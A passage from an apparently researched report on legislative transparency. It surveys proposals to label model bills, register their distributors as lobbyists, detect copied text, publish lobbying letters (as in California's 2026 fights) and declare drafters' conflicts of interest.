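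Bills to label model legislation have had little success. The New Hampshire General Court's *House Bill 441* (2019) would have required the official analysis of any bill based on a model act to name the act's source. If the legislator did not name the source, an outsider could submit the model to the committee chair, who would have ten business days to rule on the request. In September 2020 a House committee voted 9–1 against pursuing the idea. According to Granite State Progress' *HB 245* (2018), an advocacy group had supported an earlier attempt after counting 30 ALEC model bills in the 2011–2012 session, 16 of which became law. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1150* proposed a procedure much like New Hampshire's, but with the source named in the bill's fiscal note.

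The New Hampshire bill covered only organisations that formally adopt a model bill and distribute it in more than one state. It would have applied to the ULC, which already publishes everything, but not to a company that privately gave one legislator a draft.

Other legislators tried to make the distributors of model bills register as lobbyists. PR Watch's *"ALEC Accountability Act" Introduced in Wisconsin* reports that Mark Pocan's Wisconsin bill covered any body that proposes "uniform, model, suggested, or recommended legislation", wording broad enough to include the ULC. Pocan told HuffPost that he did not expect the bill to pass, and in 2019 Taylor was still proposing a similar law. The sponsor of a Minnesota bill told the Star Tribune that it would also have covered a coalition of environmentally minded legislators. Registration would show that a group was lobbying but would not identify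 the bills it had written.

### Searching for copied text

Software can find some of the model bills that legislators do not label as such. Political scientists writing for LSE combined text comparison with network analysis to study whether states borrow wording from one another or from interest groups. Earlier studies could not answer this question because they mostly recorded whether a state had adopted a policy. Reporters have used similar methods, but their work depends on newsroom budgets. The Center for Public Integrity closed in 2025, and another organisation now keeps its website as an archive, according to a notice on *If corporations write a bill, should lawmakers have to tell you*.

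A legislature could run such software on every new bill and publish the matches before the first hearing. This would be cheap and would not depend on anyone's honesty. The software would still miss paraphrases and unpublished drafts, and companies would have a new reason to keep their drafts private.

### Hiring technical staff

From 1972 to 1995 Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, which studied scientific questions for both parties. Republicans closed it to save money after they won control of Congress. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, set up a team that does similar work. Such staff can tell legislators whether a company's technical claims are true, but they mostly write reports rather than bills, and legislators don't have to read the reports.

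California's many sponsored bills suggest that a large staff does not remove the demand for outside drafts, though it may help legislators judge them. Wisconsin has a cheaper approach. According to the State Bar of Wisconsin, working groups there compare uniform acts with existing state law and sometimes recommend keeping the existing law. The public cannot learn from either approach who wrote a bill.

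### Publishing comments

California's legislature receives lobbying letters through an online portal that the public cannot see. Staff will provide the letters for a particular bill on request, but the legislature refused to give the news organisation CalMatters direct access to the portal. CalMatters asked for all the letters the Assembly had received between 1 January and 10 February 2026, and got them in May. By then many of the bills had changed heavily, moved to the other house or died.

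Two bills would have required the legislature to post the letters online. Greg Wallis, a Republican, introduced AB 2063, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Democrat whose committee had added compulsory audits to SB 1047, introduced AB 2557. CalMatters (2026) reported in May that neither had received a hearing. Blanca Pacheco, who chairs the Assembly Rules Committee, said through a spokesperson that she supported the goal but preferred to pursue it without a law. The spokesperson cited technical, privacy, accessibility and cost problems. *California Lawmakers Reject Lobbying Transparency Bills to Explore Other Options* (Cai, 2026) reported that the bills were still on hold in early June.

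Those problems cannot be very difficult, because at least ten state legislatures, including West Virginia's and Hawaii's, already post such letters. Because Hawaii posts them, readers can compare the changes Google requested to a chatbot bill with the final act. They cannot check requests that Google made in conversation. Publication also does little to help groups that cannot afford to follow hundreds of bills, although it lets them see what better-funded lobbyists have asked for.

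### Declaring conflicts of interest

Even the Uniform Law Commission has had to consider its members' conflicts of interest, since many commissioners are practising lawyers whose clients may have a stake in an act. Anita Ramasastry, then its president, wrote in its *Annual Report* that she had asked a group to examine the conflict-of-interest policy and consider new guidance.

If everyone who helped draft SB 1047 or testified for it had filed a short statement of their interests, California's legislators would have learned of Dan Hendrycks's stake in an AI testing company before he spoke for the bill. Such statements would reveal less about Google or Amazon, whose interests are usually obvious once people know they are involved. They also wouldn't show whether those interests had influenced any clause.

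Legislators also have conflicts of interest. Taylor's Wisconsin bill and the Minnesota bill would have required disclosure when a group like ALEC paid for a legislator to attend its meetings. In 2015 the California businessman John Cox went further and proposed a ballot initiative that would have made elected officials wear the names of their ten largest donors at public legislative meetings. The initiative did not reach the ballot.
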